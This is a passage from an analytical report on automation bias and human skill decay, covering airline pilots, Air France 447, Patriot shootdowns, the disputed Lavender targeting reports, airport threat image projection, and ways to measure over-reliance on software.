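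Pedersen and colleagues recorded withdrawal time, with medians of 9 minutes for experienced doctors and 10 for inexperienced ones. Both groups took longer when the AI was on. But the figures cover only procedures in which the doctor removed or sampled nothing, and the researchers left these times out of their main analysis. They don't show whether a doctor with a long list of patients searches less carefully than one with a short list, or whether months of working with AI increase that difference.

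## Airline pilots and manual flying

Unlike an endoscopist, who can stop and look again when unsure, pilots can't pause an airliner while they work out what has gone wrong. The autopilot may also disconnect without warning after hours of uneventful flight.

On a normal flight, pilots use several automated systems at once. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight director calculates how far to raise the nose or bank the wings and displays this as bars on the instrument screen. A flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. An alerting system identifies failures and often recommends a response. The pilots' job is to check all of this, for example by comparing a new course with the chart.

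These systems depend on sensors. If an Airbus A330's airspeed readings disagree badly, the autopilot disconnects and a pilot has to take over at once, like the operators in Bainbridge's plants. At cruising altitude, the pilot has little room for error. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, it stalls and no longer produces enough lift.

### Which skills last

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different systems switched off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no mistakes.

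The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well. With the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed from 1 of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds by more than ten knots, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but that difference could be due to chance. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. Their control was worst during the busy moments when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. At that point, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

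They had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer:

| Task | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

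In the exercise that Casner and colleagues studied, nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors.

The researchers also disabled the failure alerts without telling the pilots, then made instruments go wrong. When every airspeed reading was false, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling failures in training did no better than the rest.

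Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots who use automation for a long time keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that go with them. They cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others that had a similar result. Its participants learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. That experiment tested the same people twice, so it is better evidence of loss than the study by Casner and colleagues, although airline pilots don't stop flying altogether.

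The 747 pilots had no earlier scores for comparison, so nobody knows how well they once navigated by beacon. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, but none practised navigating by beacons alone. Navigation may have suffered more because it got less practice, rather than because thinking skills fade faster.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop keeping track of what the automation does gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, pilots would first check less, and their skills would decline as a result. But with 16 pilots,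 the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a pilot who was tired that day might do badly on both measures.

### Recent practice and long experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009; journal version 2010) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline just after their routine licence check. The pilots flew a simulator approach with one engine out, a crosswind, and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Cloud hid the runway at the end of the approach, so they had to climb away.

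Recent practice at flying by hand predicted how well pilots performed, but total flying hours did not. The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the previous month, ranging from none to ten. Those who had flown more of these approaches tended to keep a steadier speed (r = −0.44), with recent practice accounting for about a fifth of the variation in speed control. Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 74 measures of performance and found 12 statistically significant correlations, where chance alone would produce about four. The link is therefore probably real, though some of the individual correlations are probably flukes.

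Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared 126 pilots in four groups: captains and first officers, on short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately, and fleet was the strongest predictor of performance. A short-haul pilot may make four flights a day, whereas Ebbatson notes that a long-haul pilot may make only six or eight a month, and another pilot handles some of those approaches. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had already found an effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots.

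All three studies compare different pilots at one time. Pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often, so their skill may be a cause of their practice as well as a result of it. Some of Ebbatson's interviewees described a "catch 22" in which they risked flying badly if they switched off the automation, but their skills would decay if they left it on. Long-haul pilots may also differ from short-haul pilots in age, fatigue and the aircraft they fly. Ebbatson recommended testing the same pilots repeatedly as they moved to more automated aircraft. *Training for Automation and the Assessment of Manual Flying Skills* (2009), a summary of this research for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, also recommended tracking individual pilots.

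Even if differences in practice explain these results, they don't imply that pilots' skill declines steadily over a career. Suppose a pilot's control gets a little worse each week without practice and recovers after a couple of approaches flown by hand. If the pilot flies three such approaches every month, their skill would fluctuate around the same level for years. That level would fall only if practice became rarer, for instance after a move to long-haul flying, and it might then settle at a lower level within months.

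### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. The crew had lost reliable airspeed readings, the same kind of failure that Casner's pilots faced, but at night, in turbulent cloud at 35,000 feet. The captain had just left for his rest break, and two copilots were flying.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
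|---|---|
| 0:00 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the speed sensors. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 0:31 | The speed display on the left side is correct again. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot at the controls selects full power and keeps raising the nose. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
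| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The aircraft had climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The crew needed to lower the nose, but the French investigators concluded that they never understood they were in a stall. The stall warning was misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the sensor readings that triggered the warning, so the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up.

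The investigators attributed much of this to training. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Both had rehearsed a loss of airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the stream of failure messages they received over the Atlantic.

The investigators also criticised the cockpit design. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed, and the flight director's bars vanished and reappeared, at times prompting the copilot to raise the nose. Other crews were confused too. In 17 similar incidents the investigators reviewed, crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many doubted the stall warning.

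The Air France 447 crash can't show whether the copilots' skills had gradually declined. Nobody had measured their high-altitude manual flying in earlier years, and if they never learned to do it, they had no skill to lose. Looking only at crashes also leaves out crews that recovered. In October 2008, a computer fault made another A330 pitch sharply downwards, and its pilots recovered by hand. Ebbatson cites that case as evidence that people can fly highly automated aircraft and keep their manual skills, but it is also a single event and can't establish a trend.

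In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight AF447 and fined each €225,000, according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal and, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, listed inadequate pilot training among the known risks that the companies should have dealt with sooner. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and said it would appeal to France's highest court. Inadequate training could mean that the copilots had lost a skill or that they had never been taught it, and the verdict doesn't settle which.

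### What airlines can measure

The flying hours that airlines count are a poor measure of practice. In the six months before the crash, the copilot at the controls had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings. The other copilot had not landed an A330 since early March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio a few days before the accident to meet the requirement for recent experience and keep his rating valid.

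A count of hand-flown approaches would be more useful, judging by Ebbatson's results. But it would not distinguish approaches flown with the flight director on, where the pilot mostly follows the bars, from those flown without it. Casner and colleagues doubt that following the bars keeps instrument scanning sharp. The count would also leave out navigation and diagnosis, the skills that gave the pilots in their study the most trouble.

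Many airlines also run flight-data monitoring, in which software searches the recordings of ordinary flights for events such as an approach flown too fast. This captures what pilots do outside tests, but while the autopilot is on, the recordings mostly show how well the autopilot flies. Ebbatson also considered these events too coarse to measure manual skill. A large aircraft responds slowly, so a pilot can make many unnecessary corrections and still stay within limits.

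Ebbatson therefore measured the pilots' corrections by splitting their control movements into slow and fast oscillations and calculating the energy in each. Weaker pilots generally put more energy into their movements. Pilots who had done more hand-flying over their careers made gentler movements in parts of the exercise, although they followed the flight path no more accurately. So a change in skill might show up in control movements before it affects the flight path.

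A statistical model that combined two of these measures with two measures of accuracy matched the examiners' rating of weaker or good for about 90% of pilots, but rating every pilot good would have matched for about three-quarters of them. The model missed a quarter of the weaker pilots, and Ebbatson tested it on the same pilots used to build it. It would need a trial on new pilots, and on recordings from real aircraft, before an airline could use it as a warning.

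Recurrent simulator checks come closest to an unassisted test, but pilots of widely varying ability pass them. Examiners rated 22% of Ebbatson's pilots as notably weaker at manual flying, though none had failed the licence check they had just taken. A pilot could get much worse over several years and still pass every time. Pilots also know when a check is coming and often roughly what it will contain, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had no warning.

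The CAA summary suggests giving crews simulated faults in the automation, such as an autothrottle that fails to engage after take-off. These seeded errors test both whether pilots are watching the automation and whether they can fly. Airlines would have to keep changing the faults, or crews would learn which ones to expect.

Pilots' assessments of their own skill cannot replace tests. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence, yet believed they were still highly skilled. Ebbatson's pilots were more worried, and 77% thought that automation had made their manual flying worse. People may notice that their skills have declined but underestimate by how much.

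### Safer flying and the case for practice

Flying became much safer as automation spread. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed in 1968–1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022. Better engines, terrain warnings, air traffic control and simulator training also contributed, and better aircraft could have masked a decline in pilots' manual skills. Still, these figures are weak grounds for arguing that airlines should automate less.

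Practising manual flying on real flights has its own risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach by hand in good weather near Nottingham, lost too much speed and struck the runway with the aircraft's tail. The CAA summary recommended a risk assessment before airlines increased manual flying. Haslbeck and Hörmann instead suggest giving long-haul crews more training or letting them fly short-haul routes as well.

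Regulators have nevertheless encouraged more practice. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low, and Europe's aviation regulator gave similar advice that year. Practising in calm conditions keeps the risk down, but pilots may need the skill in a crisis. Such practice would also do little for the diagnostic skills that failed in Casner's simulator.

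Simulator training can come closer to an emergency. After the Air France 447 crash, French investigators called for mandatory, regular exercises in handling stalls, including at high altitude. Since March 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to train in recovering from full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed. FAA guidance from 2022 also treats monitoring as a skill that airlines should teach pilots, alongside manual flying.

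The skills considered normal for a pilot may also be changing. David McKenney, an airline captain who co-chaired a US working group on cockpit automation, observes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that skills once considered "typical" for a pilot are now called "basic or reversionary". An airline that tests pilots only against the current standard could miss a decline in their skills if the standard is falling too.

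## Operators of air defence and targeting systems

Air defence crews rely on a computer to plot a ballistic missile's course and time the shot, because the missile arrives too quickly for a person to do either. Airline pilots can practise flying with the autopilot off, but these crews have no manual method to practise. They still have to decide whether to let the computer fire, sometimes within a minute.

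### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system whose radar tracks aircraft and missiles and whose software classifies them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. So if an operator is unsure and does nothing, Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

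During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, one battery destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both crew members, and another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were under attack.

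The crew that shot down the Tornado could check very little. MIT Technology Review explains that operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, and that the system also sends a coded signal to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Tornado's equipment for replying had failed, so anyone who doubted the icon would have had no reply to contradict it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures.

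The second shootdown followed an attempt to give people more control. Hawley describes the sequence:

1. After the Tornado incident, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. The software stayed in automatic mode.
2. Radar interference made the software report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot.
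4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

According to this account, nobody decided to shoot, and the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considers unfair.

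### Why the crews trusted the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three main problems. The identification signals worked very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

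The panel noted that this procedure would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose there are A real attackers and F friendly flights, and the software mistakes a friendly flight for an attacker with probability e. If the system fires at everything it classifies as an attacker, the share of its shots that are wrong is

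Fe / (A + Fe).

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,500. But with only nine real missiles, two of the 11 engagements were wrong, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same software would have been wrong in about 0.2% of its engagements. How far an operator should trust a decision to fire therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the software. (Two mistakes are too few for a precise error rate, and one flight could pass several batteries.)

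Hawley traces the crews' trust back to the 1991 Gulf War. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from a system built for nuclear war. During the Gulf War, the Army used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and came to trust it. Over the following years, it assigned less experienced crews and shortened their training, which consisted largely of rote drills. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require of the human.

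Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992 and may see what happened in 2003 as proof that he was right, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust. Both accounts describe a loss of human control over 12 years, through a few decisions about modes, staffing and training. They don't show that individual operators gradually became less careful. Some of the crews in 2003 may never have learned to question the software.

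The Army later taught operators how to question the system's classifications, and the Air Force took over approval of Patriot shots. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script, but does not say how often they were caught.

Crews under stress can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

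### The report of 20 seconds per target

A Patriot crew must decide before the approaching object arrives. Officers who choose targets for air strikes often have more time, unless their own organisation limits it. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israeli officers were approving targets in seconds during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

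The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said software called Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. People above a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at the peak. One of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., gave the figure of 20 seconds. B. described approving dozens of targets every day, checking only that each was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

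B. said that checking had been more thorough at first. Abraham's sources date the change to about two weeks into the war, after staff had manually checked several hundred of Lavender's choices and found 90% of them correct. The army then told officers that they could adopt its choices without examining the underlying intelligence. If this is accurate, much of the decline in checking happened abruptly, because of an order.

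The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects the report. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence and says it can't be the sole basis for identifying a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify each target, another officer must approve it, and a commander must decide on each strike.

The statement describes the required procedures but gives no figures for how long reviews took. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, noticed that the military's earlier responses didn't explicitly deny the 20-second figure either. But B.'s account of one job can't establish how other officers worked. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", and attribute how Lavender was used to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined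 the available evidence on Lavender and three other tools and could not document when or where the military used them. The 20-second figure therefore remains a disputed claim from an unnamed source in one publication.

Elliott tried to test B.'s claim of 20 seconds per target against public figures. They show haste but don't corroborate the claim. The Israeli air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott doubts that about ten military lawyers on duty could have reviewed them properly. Yet his figures would give each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as B. described. A former military lawyer replied to the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review. The strikes also came before the date when, according to Abraham's sources, officers could start adopting Lavender's choices automatically.

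### What seconds per decision can show

In 20 seconds, a reviewer can hear whether a voice is male but can't read the intelligence behind a rating. If B.'s figure is right, B. did not independently examine the evidence at that stage. Someone else might have done so earlier or later, as the military's procedures require.

A longer review isn't necessarily better. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking that the target was male could not catch these errors, however long it took. If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked and the check caught almost none of them, about 3,700 would have remained on the list. (That is an estimate of people marked, not of people killed, and it assumes that the error rate in the sample applied to everyone.)

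The assumption is doubtful because the threshold kept changing. B. said that officers lowered it on days when they ran out of targets, while superiors shouted for more. A lower threshold would presumably include more people who didn't belong to an armed group, so the 90% accuracy found in the original sample would no longer apply. Reviewers could have kept spending 20 seconds per target while the share of mistakes grew.

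Review times also don't show why people hurried. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. If officers had orders to accept the targets Lavender identified, some quick approvals were obedience, and teaching those officers about automation bias would have made little difference.

### Does knowing about AI help?

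*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested whether people's reliance on AI varies with what they know about it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

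Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

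But changing an answer isn't necessarily over-reliance. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is also little data at the top of the scale. And because the curve compares different people, it doesn't show that anyone's reliance rises and then falls as they learn.

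The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of deadlines. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds came last and could differ in how much of the aircraft was visible as well as in the time allowed.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. Cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, and the comparison group after 23%. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was said to be well tested as when it was not, but the difference between advisers barely affected the comparison group.

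Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against 52%, so they had more reason to keep their first answers. Practice at identifying aircraft may have protected them as much as knowing about AI. The experiment can't separate the two, and none of the cadets was running a real air defence system.

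### How authority can move without a change of rules

People can lose decision authority even if they know when the machine is wrong. Suppose Marta may overrule the software whenever she likes, but has to write a justification each time. If she has an average of t seconds per transfer, an approval takes a seconds and a refusal takes r seconds more, the largest share of transfers she can refuse is

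(t − a) / r.

If approving a transfer takes 5 seconds and refusing one takes another five minutes, she can refuse up to 18% of transfers when she has 60 seconds for each, 5% when she has 20 seconds, and only about 0.3% when she has 6 seconds. The software is wrong in 1% of transfers, so at 6 seconds each she would have to let most of its errors through even if she recognised every one instantly.

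Her formal powers are the same in all three cases, and she doesn't have to trust the software any more than before. Her manager only has to send her more transfers without hiring anyone. If the bank then treats her low refusal rate as proof that the software is reliable, it may send her even more.

The evidence for each part of this mechanism varies. The Patriot reviews document that automatic mode changed the default, so that the system fired unless an operator intervened. Abraham's sources describe less checking and pressure to produce more targets, but the military disputes their account. An NZ Herald report based on more than a dozen interviews also cites critics who say automation made it easier to produce targets in large numbers.

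It is less clear whether refusing a target takes more justification than approving one. Doctors need more justification to depart from NarxCare's advice than to follow it, and Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's choices essentially as orders. But none of these accounts measured how much effort a refusal took. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board wanted to punish an officer for failing to stop a shot. Such punishment would encourage refusals, but it would come only after an accident.

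When a reviewer loses authority, it may pass to other people rather than to the machine. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers set the threshold above which Lavender could mark someone as a target. By lowering it, they could add thousands of people to the list, while an officer like B. approved them one at a time. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly argued in The National (2024) that because people set the rules of engagement, the fault may lie in those rules rather than in the software.

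### When machines give commanders more time

Software that gathers information faster could leave people more time to think. The IDF says its tools let staff concentrate on assessment and verification. The US military uses the Maven Smart System to find and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

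Software that speeds up information gathering gives commanders more time for each decision only if the number of decisions doesn't rise too much. Suppose an officer spends 50 minutes gathering information about a target and 10 minutes deciding. If software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes, the officer has 50 minutes to decide. But if superiors now expect five targets an hour, the officer has only two minutes for each decision, down from 10 without the software.

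The number of targets has grown. Kahn and colleagues credit such systems with helping the US attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that Israel's list of possible targets in Iran grew by hundreds of percent after the two countries' 12-day war, though staff numbers grew too. Without records of how long people spent on each decision, outsiders can't tell whether faster analysis led to more careful judgments or simply to more strikes.

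Giving people more control over each shot can make missile defence less effective. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles because operators who tried to control each engagement could be overwhelmed. People can still decide beforehand when to use automatic mode, with more time to consider how many friendly aircraft are nearby. This works only if everyone who gives orders knows which mode is on.

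## Detecting over-reliance during live operations

An air defence crew may serve for years without facing a real missile, so its commanders have few results to judge whether it would question the software in time. Similarly, airport screeners, who search X-ray images of passengers' bags, almost never see a real bomb. Waiting for a missed bomb would reveal far too late that screeners had stopped looking carefully, so many airports test them with images of fictional bombs.

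### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports call this method threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

1. For about 3% of bags, the software added a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item to the image of the real bag.
2. The screener searched the image as usual and pressed a button on suspecting a threat.
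3. The screen immediately showed whether the item was fictional.
4. If it was, the screener examined the same bag again without the added item. If it wasn't, officers searched the bag by hand or tested it for explosives.
5. The software recorded whether the screener had found or missed each fictional item.

A screener's hit rate is the share of fictional items they find. It resembles Marta's catch rate on seeded errors, but in the study it measured attention and skill rather than reliance. The X-ray machines did not detect explosives automatically, so screeners had no machine verdict to accept or reject. An airport whose machines do mark suspicious objects could measure over-reliance by inserting threats and leaving them unmarked. Similarly, Marta's bank could take an old fraud, change the names and mark it "release".

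The idea predates airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. It trains people as well as measuring their performance, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones and real bombs are too rare to provide any feedback.

The scores also have consequences. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

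### How well the hit rate works

A handful of fictional items is a poor measure of one screener's performance, because some items are much harder to find than others. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years to find out how many items are enough. They split each screener's responses in half and compared the two scores to calculate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck.

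About 100 fictional items gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions that affect an individual call for at least 0.8. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r],

so 200 items would give about 0.82. The average screener saw 345 in six months and would need about three months to reach 0.8.

Over the four years, average hit rates rose to about 90% and the scores bunched together near the top. By the last six months, it took 189 items to reach a reliability of 0.7, up from 93 at the start. This bunching makes it harder to rank screeners, but it doesn't make it harder to detect that one of them has got worse. By the sample-size formula used for Marta, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 items per period, and a fall from 80% to 70% about 290. The greater risk is that high scores on easy items hide a decline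 in finding difficult ones.

Buser and colleagues tested whether the hit rate reflects the detection of real objects by comparing it with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. By that estimate, a screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation below average would find about 72% of the items, and one whose hit rate was one standard deviation above average would find about 85%.

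This is decent evidence that the hit rate measures something real. It doesn't show that the hit rate gives advance warning, because the researchers used fictional items from the six months before and the six months after each covert test. An earlier study by Mitroff and others found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

### Recognisable tests and changed expectations

Some fictional items look fake. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, 34% of the images appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie openly in a tray where no attacker would leave it. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of images with a bag.

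*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners, which suggests that the visual flaws don't distort the scores much. Screeners found items more easily when the items lay at an odd angle to everything else in the image, but removing that flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate doesn't cover implausible hiding places, which may be one reason screeners did better on fictional items than in covert tests.

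Screeners may also remember items they have seen before. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from better searching and how much from familiarity. This is a serious weakness for detecting over-reliance, because growing familiarity with the tests could offset a decline in attention and leave the hit rate flat.

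The tests also change the work. Marta's software is wrong in 1% of transfers, so if the bank planted errors in another 3%, she would encounter errors about four times as often. She would probably check more, which is useful, but her catch rate during frequent testing might be higher than it would be if the bank stopped the tests.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through projection may take instant feedback that a bag contains no fictional item to mean that the bag is safe. Covert tests with real objects help prevent this, but they cost more. Projection also costs money because someone has to keep producing and checking new images. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes the company's work on the UK's images, which it has supported for over 20 years.

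### Comparing the indicators

Seeded errors are one of several ways to look for over-reliance. The last column of the table shows the closest thing to evidence that each indicator gives early warning.

| Indicator | What it can detect | What else could move it | How people can game it | Closest evidence of early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Someone who has almost stopped rejecting output | Better software; penalties for refusing | Reject a few harmless outputs | None |
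| Decision time | Approvals too fast for any check | Practice; easier cases; interruptions | Wait before clicking | None |
| Verification before acceptance | Skipped checks, such as unopened histories | Easier cases; better software; slow records | Open the history without reading it | A third of surveyed programmers said they had become less careful, but nobody measured their later errors |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | Failure to stop known errors | Harder or more familiar tests; more frequent tests | Learn to recognise tests; flag everything | Over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted over-reliance in the next ten |
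| Unassisted test | Lost skill or, if the test is a surprise, reduced effort | Harder cases; nerves | Practise just beforehand; use another AI secretly | Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas without AI, but AI may not be the cause |
| Gaze | Places where a person didn't look | Experience that makes searching more efficient | Look without paying attention | Tesla drivers' glances changed over a month, but the study didn't measure crashes |
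| Interaction patterns | Copying unread text; never consulting the task | The type of task; a time limit; personal habits | Make cosmetic edits | Patterns accompanied over-reliance in the same 15-minute task |

None of these studies shows that an indicator changes before a team's results do. Swaroop's experiment with imaginary aliens comes closest, but early over-reliance in that experiment predicted further over-reliance, not a later rise in harm.

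When Marta starts missing more errors, the bank's results get worse the same day. Seeded errors give an earlier warning only because the bank needs far fewer of them than ordinary transfers to see the change. An unassisted test could give warning before results get worse, since her skill might decline for months while the software kept results good.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

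Employers usually have the override rate already, because the software records every rejection. In the notation used earlier, it is

R = mq + (1 − m)s,

where m is the machine's error rate, q is the catch rate and s is the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly rejects.

If Marta never rejects a correct verdict from her software, her override rate can range only from zero, when she catches none of its errors, to 1%, when she catches them all. If she catches 60% of them, the rate is 0.6%.

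An override rate can also stay the same while checking gets worse, as in the earlier example of 100 disagreements. Marta would still overrule about 0.6% of verdicts if she caught only 20% of the errors and wrongly rejected 0.4% of the correct verdicts. If the supplier halved the software's error rate, her override rate would halve too, even if she checked as well as before.

A low rate becomes informative once the bank has separate evidence of how often the software is wrong. Suppose an audit shows that the software is still wrong in 1% of transfers, and Marta approves 1,000 in a row. A clerk who caught 60% of errors would do that only about once in 400 runs of 1,000 transfers. The bank could reasonably suspect that she had stopped checking.

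The bank could also review the few verdicts she rejects, roughly one a day if she handles 200 transfers daily. That would show whether her rejections were sound but reveal nothing about the errors she missed.

### An alarm rule for seeded errors

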